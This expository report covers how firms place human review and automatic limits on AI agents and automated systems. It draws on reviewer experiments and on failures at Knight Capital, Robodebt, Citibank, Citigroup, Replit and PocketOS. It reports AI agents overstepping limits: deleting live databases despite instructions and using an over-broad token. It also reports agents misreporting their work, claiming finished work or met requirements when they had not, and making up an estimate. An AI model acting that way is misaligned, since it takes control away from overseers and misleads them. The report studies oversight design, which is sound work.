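### How better agents change the spacing

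The simulated agent got each step right between 87.5% and 93% of the time, so it completed about a third of tasks without an error. Zhou and colleagues based the per-step rates on their own early runs of real agents, and noted that the completion rate is consistent with benchmark scores of around 30% from models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5. The best agents of late 2026 can complete much longer tasks than those models could, so the simulated success rates are out of date.

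A firm has to measure accuracy on its own cases, because accuracy varies too much between tasks for a single figure to apply to all of them. Two of the systems in the clinical audits by Chatrath and colleagues got about 73% of answers right. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) describes a coding model that submitted finished work in every trial, though an independent check found that it had solved only 44% of the problems.

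The effect of higher accuracy on the spacing of checks is easier to work out. In a hypothetical 16-step task with the timings Zhou and colleagues used for image editing, a user takes ten seconds to confirm a result, three to inspect a step and ten to redo one. The user already checks at the end and is considering another check halfway through.

If each step is right 91% of the time, the first eight steps contain an error in 53% of runs. Finding it halfway avoids redoing the last eight steps, which would take 80 seconds, so the average saving is 42 seconds. The halfway check also shortens the search for later errors, which saves another six seconds on average. Together, these savings far exceed the ten seconds the check takes. If each step is right 99% of the time, they fall to about six seconds and two seconds, which is less than the check takes. The researchers' own calculations show the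 same pattern, with the best plan having a check at nearly every step when accuracy is 70% or lower and only the final check when it is 99%.

More accurate agents therefore need fewer checks along the way if the aim is to save time, but they may still need one before the payment becomes irreversible. Even if an agent gets each step right 99.9% of the time, a 16-step payment goes wrong 1.6% of the time. If an error costs 2,000 dollars and the reviewer catches 80% of errors, the final review saves an average of 25 dollars per payment and costs 4. Each step would have to be right about 99.98% of the time before the firm could drop the review on cost grounds.

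That calculation keeps the catch rate at 80% while errors become rarer, which is probably too generous to the reviewer.

### Older evidence on rare errors and trusted machines

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had people look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. People who seldom find anything tend to stop looking sooner, and they need more convincing before they report a find.

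The percentages from Wolfe and colleagues may not carry over from searching images to comparing account numbers. But the reviewer who checks every supplier payment before release sees one error in every 125, close to the lowest rate they tested, so the scenario in which that reviewer catches only 50% of errors looks realistic.

Automation bias is a separate problem with a similar effect. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, gave students a simulated flight task in which they had to watch gauges and respond to events. Some students had an automated aid, which failed to announce certain events. They responded correctly to only 59% of those events, while students without an aid responded correctly to 97%. Both groups had the same gauges, but the students with the aid had come to rely on it to alert them. Professional pilots made similar errors in a simulator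 study that Mosier and colleagues published in 1998.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong, compared with 82% and 46% for the most experienced. Experience helped, but wrong suggestions still misled experts in cases they could probably have judged correctly by themselves.

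Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were mainly in tasks that involved making a decision, as a reviewer does. Combinations tended to gain when the person was better than the AI at the task and to lose when the AI was better. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, cite this paper as a warning about poorly designed human involvement.

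This counts against adding a reviewer who is less accurate than the software. However, average accuracy weights every error equally. A reviewer who wrongly holds a few small invoices but stops one $20,000 fraud may lower the accuracy score and still save the company money.

### People approving agents' work

In most of the early experiments, a person acted on a machine's advice. Researchers have only recently started to measure how well it works to have a person approve an agent's actions.

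Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a 25-dollar airport lounge pass. One group had to approve or deny every action, and they blocked these seven 59.6% of the time. The other 40% of the time, they clicked "allow" after seeing a plain description of the action. They spent an average of 142 seconds on the 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each.

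For a second group, a model screened the actions first and referred ten of them to people, including all seven that went too far. This saved 22 seconds on average, and the group blocked 54% of the overreach. All the failures therefore happened when a person made the decision. Having fewer prompts didn't make people noticeably stricter.

A third group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 81% of their rules. When the assistant did ask, they approved two-thirds of the actions that went too far. Overall, this group blocked only about 40% of such actions. Some of its members joined after random assignment had ended, so the comparison with the other groups is less reliable. Still, a firm whose escalation policy consists mostly of "ask a person" has left most decisions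 to whoever is asked.

Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. In the first group, 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Excluding that action, the group blocked 68% of the overreach. The accounts were also fictional, so a careless click had no real consequences.

Programming allows a cleaner test, because code either meets its requirements or doesn't. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks each, with an agent to write the code. The code was correct in a third of the tasks, failed an automatic check in another third, and passed the check but had a hidden defect in the rest. The researchers had told participants that the check covered only basic functions.

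Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. In 79% of the tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers 57%, although these groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, so a firm that picks reviewers for that experience may be selecting for the wrong skill.

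The researchers also recorded eye movements and heart rate and found no reliable sign of whether someone was about to miss a defect. Time spent on the task was more informative. Participants spent 10.8 minutes when they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it, though some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the code.

Subject experts did about as well in *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI system that rates teaching videos. They rejected 44% of the errors that the researchers had planted in its ratings and 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the largest errors and 29% of the smallest.

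Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of 12 people each at a large technology company, with an agent that browses the web. In the first, the agent had to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. It couldn't find the youth price and made up an estimate in six runs. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. In the last study, participants judged finished answers, half of which were wrong. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with the standard display.

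| Study | Reviewers | Share of cases that were wrong | Catch rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Yan | 34 members of the public approving every action | 39% | 60% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | 12 technology employees, standard display | 50% | 54% |
| *EduPanel* | Subject experts | 25% | 44% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 programmers, hidden defects only | 33%, plus 33% with a visible failure | 39% |

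Supervising an agent can still give better results than working alone. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), 22 people used websites designed to manipulate them, for example with pre-ticked boxes. Averaged over 16 kinds of manipulation, participants avoided 72% when they did the task themselves and 85% when they watched a recording of OpenAI's Operator agent doing it and could object. Much of the gain may be due to the agent, which the researchers chose because it was the most careful of six. Participants were less aware of the manipulation while watching, because they tended to follow the agent's path and look at little else.

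### What raises the catch rate, and at what cost

One remedy is to plant known errors in the queue, so that reviewers find something more often. In a 2007 follow-up, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, reduced misses when targets became rare again. The coding experiment suggests that the effect may fade quickly. Participants caught 50% of hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 9% when one correct task came in between. The 9% figure comes from 11 tasks by six people, so the true gap could be much smaller. Participants' catch rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after they had seen the results of their first three solutions, though practice may explain part of the rise.

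Planting errors costs little. A company would have to add about 440 false cases to 10,000 supplier payments to raise the error rate from 0.8% to 5%. Reviewing them at 4 dollars each would cost around 1,800 dollars, which the company would recover if the catch rate rose by only about half a percentage point. The company must be certain that the software removes every planted case before release, including those the reviewer approves.

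Showing reviewers evidence has a weaker record. In their last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared the standard display with one that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, each linked to the relevant screenshot. Participants who found an error did so in 230 seconds with the new display, compared with 271 with the old, but they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each. When they missed an error, their confidence averaged 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old. Green ticks beside the requirements may have contributed to this higher confidence, because they were based on the agent's own claims to have met the requirements, even when it hadn't.

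A firm can also make reviewers decide for themselves before they see the software's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested this along with other ways of making people think first. Taken together, these methods reduced acceptance of wrong AI advice compared with simply showing an explanation, though participants disliked the most effective designs. In *EduPanel*, experts had their own ratings and could revise them after seeing the AI's. When the AI's rating was a planted error, they changed only 21% of their ratings, and 17% of those changes went the wrong way, so the errors rarely misled them. The study compared right and wrong AI ratings, so it can't show how much having their own ratings helped.

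Deciding before seeing the software's answer takes the reviewer roughly as long as doing the case by hand. Some people will spend that time anyway. In the workshops behind *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), most participants who had to oversee an AI grader began by regrading all the tests themselves. For a payment, the reviewer could decide first on only the most important field, by looking up the account number in the original contract before the software displays the number it has.

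Easier verification seems to help when it lets people test the answer itself. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2023), people solving mazes with AI help accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation made checking much easier than solving the maze. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer caught none of the wrong figures in a set of drafts without looking anything up, 32% with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. At the three minutes per lookup that the experimenters assumed, going from three lookups to nine would add 18 minutes. People may search quite differently from an AI, but a button that opens the contract at the right page should make them more likely to do the first lookup.

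The last remedy is a second reviewer, which doubles the review time. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system caught 71, and the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were places where Litvak had deleted information. Litvak didn't count false alarms, which would also add up across systems.

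Adding a second person may help less. Skitka and colleagues (2000), in *Automation Bias and Errors*, found that two-person crews in a flight simulator were no better than individuals at avoiding errors caused by automation. Crew members talk to each other, so they aren't independent reviewers. But even reviewers who never meet tend to miss the same errors, because some are harder to catch. In the coding experiment, the share of participants who fixed the defect ranged from 8% for the hardest task to 75% for the easiest. If reviewers had an 8% chance of catching half of a firm's errors and a 75% chance of catching the rest, one reviewer would catch 41.5% of all errors. A second would raise this to about 55%, not the 66% expected if every error were equally hard. The firm would gain more by giving the second reviewer different evidence, such as a phone call to the supplier.

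### Laboratory reviewers and professional ones

Professional reviewers may check more carefully than these participants because they know the work, can ask a colleague and may lose their jobs over a bad approval. But they may also check less carefully if errors are rare. At least a quarter of the cases in the four experiments in the table were wrong, whereas an approver of supplier payments may go all morning without seeing an error. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reported that how closely they watch an agent depends on the perceived risk, their trust in it, the time they have and how tired they are. Most participants in the experiments worked for an hour or less, which is too short to show much about the effect of tiredness.

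The results for pilots, radiologists and teaching experts suggest that professional status alone is unlikely to solve the problem. A firm could reasonably start by assuming that reviewers catch 40% to 60% of subtle errors, then measure its own rate. Models often assume a higher rate. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of US food assistance payments, assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors that AI flags, and tests no rate below 60%. Reviewers may be able to reach 80% there because a flag shows them where to look, but that rate would be optimistic for someone who has to find the error unaided.

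Two assumptions of the placement models hold up fairly well in the experiments: finding an error early saves rework, and people check short stretches of work faster than long ones. The experiments don't support the assumptions that inspectors are perfect or that the catch rate is the same for every error and position. A firm therefore can't choose where to place a review before estimating the catch rate there.

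Reviewing changes of bank details is still worthwhile at these lower catch rates. If reviewers catch only 39% of errors, checking the changed details avoids $78,000 of losses for $1,200 of work, or $65 for each dollar spent. Checking every payment before release avoids about $3.30 for each dollar spent. An automatic rule that costs nothing to run and blocks no legitimate payments could match that check by preventing 27% of the losses, compared with 68% if reviewers caught 80% of errors. Lower catch rates therefore strengthen the case for replacing the routine check with limits and having people review only the few changes that affect many later payments.

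## Failures in finance, government and software, and where the last human check stood

Experiments can measure how often reviewers miss an error, but not what the error does to a working service. Investigations of real failures show how long a mistake ran, who noticed it and how hard it was to fix. The best records come from regulators, courts and public inquiries, which can compel people to hand over documents. Accounts of failures by AI agents are less detailed, because most come from the companies involved. The useful questions in each case are where the last human check was, what the reviewer saw, how fast the harm grew, how it stopped and whether anyone could undo it.

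### A missed server at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. For 45 minutes on 1 August 2012, its automated order router traded shares that no customer had asked for, and the firm lost over $460 million. These details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the US Securities and Exchange Commission's case against the firm. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

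The router split each customer order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. It still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg used a counter to detect when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked. In 2012 its engineers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once activated the old function.

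On 27 July, Knight began installing the new code in stages on eight servers, but a technician missed one. No second technician checked the installation, and no written procedure required a check. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which could no longer tell when an order was complete and kept sending more orders. It turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades.

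Nobody reviewed the change between its installation and live trading. Knight still had a chance to catch the mistake that morning. From about 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". The market opened at 9:30, which left almost an hour and a half to act, about twice as long as the failure itself lasted. But Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, staff generally didn't read them, and nobody acted on them.

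Once trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account that held unmatched trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where it came from. Their monitoring tool relied on people watching it and produced no automatic alerts. It also didn't display the limits that applied, and it fell behind when volumes were high.

The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to the router. By the end, the unwanted positions totaled about $6.65 billion, counting both shares bought and shares sold. If they grew evenly, they passed $2 million in less than a second, and even a $2 billion limit would have stopped the router within 14 minutes if it had been connected.

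In the earlier payment example, most of the delay came from detecting the fault. Staff at Knight saw the position when the market opened, but spent most of the 45 minutes trying to stop the trading. They tried to repair the system while it was still sending orders, and at one point removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which caused those servers to run Power Peg too. Although staff were watching, Knight had no procedure that told them when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, so it lacked a usable kill switch.

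The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have averted the event. This is plausible, because comparing eight servers is much easier than finding a subtle error in a payment. Software could also have made the comparison. But either check would have caught only this kind of fault, while a working limit would have contained a fault from any source.

Knight had received a smaller warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million because one of its desks kept using test data after a weekend disaster recovery exercise. It fixed that specific problem but didn't consider whether other systems could also send wrong orders. Knight could not reverse the losing trades from the 2012 failure, and it also paid a $12 million penalty (SEC, 2013).

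### Robodebt and the officers it removed

At Knight, the missing check was an oversight. Australia's Robodebt scheme took people out of the decision on purpose, to save money.

The scheme looked for people who had under-reported their earnings while receiving benefits. It compared the income benefit recipients had declared with data from the tax office. If the two didn't match and the person provided no acceptable evidence, the system averaged the tax office's figure over the period and calculated a debt from the result.

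Someone might earn $26,000 in six months of work and then claim benefits for six months without any income. Averaging the $26,000 over the year's 26 fortnights gives $1,000 a fortnight, so the person appears to have earned that much while claiming benefits, although they truthfully reported earning nothing.

Officials had used averaging before, but only in limited circumstances and often after the recipient had agreed that the figure reflected their real income. The Royal Commission, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, said in a passage reproduced by the association Self-Employed Australia that compliance officers had previously taken part in these cases. Under the new scheme, it said, the department applied averaging automatically and aimed to "reduce (and preferably obviate) human involvement" on its side, and the predicted savings depended on this reduction.

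In most cases, the last human check was therefore the recipient, who saw a discrepancy and had to supply evidence against it. This form of contestability puts the work of proving an error on the person least able to do it.

The scheme ran from a pilot in early 2015 until late 2019, according to Services Australia, the agency responsible for the payments. By Christmas 2016 it had grown from a limited release to sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ, the journal of the Law Society of New South Wales. At that rate, each month of delay in stopping it added about 87,000 notices.

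InDaily Queensland's *Government follows robodebt report in full, meaning more humans at Centrelink* (2023) reported that the government wrongfully recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people. That is an average of about $2,000 each. An escalation rule based on the size of the debt would have let most of these cases through without human review, because the harm came from the number of cases.

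No monitoring system stopped Robodebt. InDaily Queensland reports that the inquiry heard evidence that officials ignored serious questions and advice about whether the scheme was legal. The Federal Court ruled it unlawful. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commision* (2024), the government settled a class action in 2020 and reduced to zero all debts that it had raised wholly or partly through averaging. Repayment could not undo the distress that LSJ describes among families who received debt notices at Christmas and young people whom the demands drove to despair.

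Keeping the officers would probably have helped, because they could have asked for payslips before raising a debt and would have slowed the scheme down. If each case took an officer an hour, 20,000 cases a week would have occupied more than 500 full-time staff, so the department would have had to start with far fewer. But officers instructed to apply averaging would still have approved unlawful debts, because the rule itself was wrong and a person who reviews individual cases may have no authority to question it.

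IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes a lawyer who took the key message of the Commission's report to be that there should have been a human in the loop. In the recommendation on automated decisions that IDM reproduces, the Commission instead called for a clear path for people to seek review, a plain explanation of how the process works, and publication of the business rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them.

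The Commission's emphasis on the rules seems right. In its preface, which appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the Commission calls income averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology". An expert could have seen that from the rule alone, and one review before launch would have protected all 381,000 people. The reviewer would have needed the power to block the launch, since officials received advice about the legal problem and ignored it.

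The Australian Government accepted all 56 recommendations, some only in principle. Its *Government Response* nevertheless emphasised putting people back at the centre of human services, and ministers pointed to thousands of new permanent jobs. More staff may well improve the service, but they wouldn't by themselves have corrected the calculation.

### Three approvals for the Revlon payment

Unlike Knight, Citibank had two people checking the work of a third. On 11 August 2020, it meant to pay interest to the lenders on a loan to Revlon, the cosmetics company, but it also sent them the outstanding principal, which was not due for another three years.

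The Second Circuit's *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022), a US federal appeals court judgment, explains how the payment came about. Some lenders were exchanging their part of the loan for a new one, and Revlon decided to pay every lender the interest accrued so far. The easiest way to do this in Citibank's software, and perhaps the only way, was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan. Staff then had to direct the principal, about $894 million, to an internal account so that it never left the bank.

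Under Citibank's "six-eye" procedure, one person enters a payment, another verifies it and a senior manager gives final approval. All three completed their steps. The trial judge, Jesse Furman, found that staff had to change three settings in the software to keep the principal inside the bank, and that all three people believed changing one was enough. A warning before the payment went out showed that funds would leave the bank, but not how much. The same warning would have appeared on a correct payment, since the interest was supposed to leave the bank.

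All three shared the same wrong belief about the software, so the extra approvals added very little protection. A second crew member also added very little protection in the flight simulator experiments.

The bank already had better evidence, because at 4:54 that afternoon it had received Revlon's money for the interest but none for the principal. A rule that compared the amount going out with the amount coming in would have exposed the mistake without anyone needing to understand the three settings. It would also hold some legitimate payments, such as those where a bank briefly lends its own money, so a person would still have to review the exceptions. Displaying the total in the final warning would have been a cheaper improvement, since someone who expects to send only interest might well stop on seeing an extra $894 million.

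Nearly all of the harm happened the moment the money left. Citibank noticed the next day and asked for the principal back, but by then it was in a weak position. Revlon was in serious financial trouble and parts of the loan were trading at 20% to 30% of face value, so any lender who kept the money did far better than it could have by selling its share of the loan.

Lenders who had received about $385 million agreed to return it, but others refused to give back more than $500 million, according to the law firm Choate (2022). In February 2021, the trial court ruled that they could keep the money. The appeals court overturned the ruling in September 2022 because the lenders had notice of the mistake and weren't yet entitled to repayment. Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2020), a running record of the case, shows that Citibank had settled with all ten lenders by 16 December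 2022. This was 28 months after the payment, which had taken about an hour to send.

### A $444 billion order at Citigroup in London

Another part of the same group made an input error in May 2022, and this time automatic limits stopped most of the resulting trade. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) both investigated. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) gives the fullest account of the trade.

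A trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The order form accepted either a dollar value or a number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. At about $7,684 a unit, this created an order to sell $444 billion of shares.

The trader did check the amount. One field on the screen should have shown the value of the basket at the previous day's prices, but its data feed was down and the software used a price of −1 instead. Multiplying 58 million by −1 gives −58 million, which looked like the $58 million sale the trader expected. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total, but the trader looked only at this one.

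The software then displayed 711 warnings in a single box. Only the first 18 were visible, and the trader would have had to go through 40 screens to read them all. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 were hard blocks, which a trader can't override, and the rest were soft blocks, which a trader can. A warning about the basket's total value would have been the most useful, but because of the missing data it showed only that the system could not find the figure. The trader clicked "Override soft warnings". A final box showed the remaining total, about $196 billion, over 3,000 times the intended amount, and the trader clicked "OK".

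| Stage | Value of the orders |
|---|---:|
| Trader's intended sale | $58 million |
| Order as entered | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks before the trading system | $248 billion |
| Not accepted by the trading system | $7 billion |
| Suspended after trading began | $163 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | $1.4 billion |

Automatic controls stopped about 94% of the basket by value, while the trader had approved everything the software allowed. They had also chosen a program that spread the sale over the rest of the day, which limited the damage because only a small part of the order reached the market in the first 14 minutes. Citigroup still sold 24 times as much as it intended. An index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes, and the firm lost $48 million.

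The staff who monitored for such errors didn't stop it. The usual monitoring team was on leave and had handed over to another desk at 08:48, eight minutes before the order went in. That desk received 284 alerts about very large orders and escalated none of them. Instead it phoned other trading desks and checked the news to find out why the market was falling. The system used by a separate risk team filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team sent an email 20 minutes after the trade had ended, got no reply and followed up four hours later.

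The trader found the mistake at 09:07, when a separate risk screen showed a position of minus $800 million and falling instead of the expected position of about plus $1.1 billion. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the order at 09:10. This screen worked where the others had failed because it measured what had actually been bought and sold, and the trader had a clear expectation to compare it with.

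London also lacked a hard block on the total value of a basket, the limit that would have mattered most. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, and by 2022 it was set at $4 billion. The FCA found that the same block in London would have stopped the entire order. Citigroup installed it there 11 days after the incident. The block alone wouldn't stop a $3 billion basket, which in this case would still have been more than 50 times the intended size, but the firm also cut the limit on each order within a basket from $2 billion to $250 million.

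Another limit had become too loose. It suspended trading in a share if the price moved by more than a set percentage. Staff had raised that percentage from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and nobody reviewed it until after the incident. At 5%, the control would have suspended more of the orders. A firm that raises a threshold during a surge in volatility needs to set a date for lowering it.

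People can also work around a limit, as they did in an earlier loss at the same firm. In May 2018, according to the PRA, a client wanted to move about 3.5 million shares to Citigroup from another bank, which required matching orders to buy and sell the shares at the closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because they exceeded its limit of €20 million per order. Staff noticed only the rejected purchase, split it into two smaller orders and bought 2 million shares before the close, with no matching sale. The price rose and then fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. Its monitoring system hadn't linked the two orders or ranked the alerts by size. The exchange's limit worked, but staff responded to it without seeing the whole transaction.

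For the 2022 failure and the weaknesses behind it, the FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million and the PRA another £33.9 million.

### AI agents that deleted live databases

In the recent incidents with AI agents, users had asked for a human check in words, but nothing enforced it.

In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the system. The agent had explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval, Nolan (2025) reported in *Fortune*. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out the product.

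A similar failure hit PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental companies, in April 2026. Its founder, Jeremy Crane, published an account on X. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* identifies the agent as Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent deleted the production database and the backups stored with it by sending a single command to Railway, which hosted the data. The outage lasted 30 hours. At a bank with a 24-hour impact tolerance, an outage that long would have exceeded the limit by six hours.

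The agent was supposed to be working in a staging environment, a copy of the system that developers use for testing. It ran into a credentials problem and tried to solve it by itself, according to Techzine. It used an access token that PocketOS had intended for a limited purpose but that also gave broad powers over the live system.

This has led to disagreement about the cause. Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, emphasises that the agent ignored an instruction not to run destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked. Techzine's account puts more weight on the token. eWeek's *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’* reports that Crane wrote that this was not a story about "one bad agent or one bad API".

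Both explanations seem to be partly right. An ordinary script would have stopped when its credentials failed, while this agent looked for another way to finish the task. But the agent's mistake could do this much damage only because the token allowed it, and a tired employee with the same token could have deleted the same database. The permissions are also easier to fix than the agent's behavior, since a company can test whether a token can delete live data but can't be sure that an agent will always follow instructions.

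Much of the press coverage focused on the agent's explanation, in which it wrote that it had guessed instead of verifying and had "violated every principle I was given". Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* treats this as a confession without understanding. The explanation is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model asked to explain a failure will produce a plausible account whether or not it matches what happened inside the model. An investigator should rely instead on the command log and the token's permissions.

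Neither company had a true review point, because the systems accepted the agents' commands even though the users had told the agents to wait. A human on the loop could not have stopped the deletion at PocketOS either, because it took about nine seconds.

The data was recoverable in both cases. Recovery depended on whether somebody had a copy that the agent couldn't reach. eWeek reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the incident "unacceptable" and said the data had been recovered. Crane wrote that PocketOS was rebuilding its records from payment data, calendars and emails, but Railway later told Live Science that it had restored the data from its own backups.

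The changes that followed at least partly limited what agents could do. Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones, and was working on a mode in which the agent could plan but not act. It is unclear whether PocketOS or Railway added a human approval step. eWeek recommends one for irreversible actions, along with access tokens that carry narrower permissions and backups that survive the loss of the original system. Production databases are deleted so rarely that requiring approval would add almost no work. A delay could offer much the same protection. If a host kept deleted data for two days before erasing it, the deletion could be undone during that time.

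### What the cases have in common

| Case | Last human check before the harm | What people could see | How long it ran | What stopped it | Could they undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | None after the technician who installed the code | 97 unread emails, then a growing position with no clear source | 45 minutes | Knight cut off the orders, after a repair attempt made things worse | No, it lost over $460 million |
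| Robodebt, 2015–2019 | Usually none in the department | Recipients saw a discrepancy they had to explain | More than four years | A court ruling and a government decision | The money, but not the distress |
| Revlon payment, 2020 | A third approver, before release | A warning without an amount | One payment, noticed the next day | Nothing | Partly, after 28 months |
| Citigroup London, 2022 | The trader's own confirmation | A misleading value, 711 warnings and a correct total | 14 minutes | Limits stopped about 94%, and the trader cancelled the rest | No, it lost $48 million |
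| Replit, 2025 | An instruction that nothing enforced | No request for approval | One deletion | Nothing | Yes, according to the company |
| PocketOS, 2026 | An instruction that nothing enforced | No request for approval | Nine seconds | Nothing | Yes, according to the host, after a 30-hour outage |

In three of these cases, a person could have helped most by reviewing a decision that governed everything after it, well before the harm began. These decisions were the installation of new code at Knight, the averaging rule in Robodebt, and the permissions on a token at PocketOS. Each review would have taken minutes or days, without slowing the ordinary flow of orders, debts or database changes. This is consistent with the modeling results, which support reviewing a step before its errors can spread.

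The Revlon and Citigroup cases are a warning against adding approvals at the end of the chain without changing what the approver sees. The people there were present and working, but each looked at a screen that appeared to confirm what they already believed. A fourth approver with the same view of the software would probably have let the Revlon payment through.

The Citigroup case is the best evidence for limits, because hard blocks stopped $248 billion of orders that a person had just approved. But someone has to choose a limit, connect it to the system and keep it up to date. Knight had a $2 million limit that had no effect, Citigroup's London office lacked a block that its New York office had used for nine years, and a temporary change made during the pandemic became permanent. Loosening a limit is a high-stakes step because it affects every later transaction, so it would be sensible to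 require a second person's approval and an expiry date. A firm that replaces reviewers with limits still needs people to review a few settings, though not thousands of cases.

These cases can't show how often either control works, because people investigate failures and rarely publish successful catches. If 1,000 serious errors reached human reviewers, who caught 900, and another 100 errors arose in workflows without review, the public record would contain 200 failures, half of them approved by a reviewer. A reader might conclude that review makes no difference, although reviewers caught 90% of the errors that reached them.

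Even the smaller failures tend to stay hidden. Knight's $7.5 million loss in 2011 and Citigroup's $2.7 million loss in 2018 appear in these documents because regulators were investigating something much bigger. The same bias hides cases where limits worked. If New York's block stopped a mistyped basket after 2013, Citigroup had no reason to announce it.

The London figures also favour the automatic limits over the trader's own checking, because regulators calculated how much the automatic blocks stopped on one morning, but nobody counted the typing errors that the same trader had noticed and corrected on other days. Enforcement documents tend to emphasise missing controls, because a regulator has to establish that a firm broke a rule. It is easier to say afterwards that a double-check could have saved Knight than to know how many of its other installations went well without one.

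The cases are therefore good evidence of how checks fail, but not of how often they fail. To compare how well reviewers and limits work, a firm would need to know how many wrong decisions each stopped, how many each let through and how many correct decisions each delayed. Only an organisation that records ordinary days as well as disasters has those numbers.

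## How working operations trade speed against review

Few organisations publish those numbers, but many have had to decide what to do when people can't look at every case. Stock markets and banks faced this problem long before AI agents, because orders and payments arrived too fast for anyone to approve individually. Software companies face it now that AI tools write code faster than people can read it. Each of these fields has moved human judgement to a different point in the process, and it is much clearer where it moved than how the move affected losses.

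### Trading limits that people set in advance

A trading algorithm can send thousands of orders a second, so regulators require automatic checks that people set up beforehand, rather than human approval of each order.

In the United States, the main rule is Rule 15c3-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in November 2010. Before then, some brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name without checking them. A broker must now block orders that exceed preset credit or capital thresholds or appear erroneous, according to the SEC's adopting release. The checks must be automatic and run before the trade, according to JD Supra. The Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) adds that the broker must keep them under its "direct and exclusive control", with limited exceptions, so it can't simply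 rely on a customer's own limits.

The EU's standard, known as RTS 6, is more specific. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which the UK kept after leaving the EU, requires several controls on every order:

- Price collars block or cancel orders priced outside a set range.
- Maximum values and volumes stop unusually large orders.
- Message limits cap how many orders, changes and cancellations a firm can send.
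- Execution throttles count how often a strategy has run. After a set number, the system switches the strategy off until a designated employee turns it back on.

The throttle is the closest of these to a review point, because trading stops until a person decides to restart it. If a firm caps each order at €1 million and sets the throttle at 50 executions, a faulty strategy can trade at most €50 million before it stops, even if nobody has noticed the fault. If reversing the trades costs 1% of their value, the firm loses €500,000. But 20 strategies with the same fault could lose €10 million, so the firm also needs a limit on its total exposure.

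Human approval remains for the few orders that a machine has already blocked. Under RTS 6, people may let such an order through only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances, and the risk management function must verify the request before a designated person authorises it.

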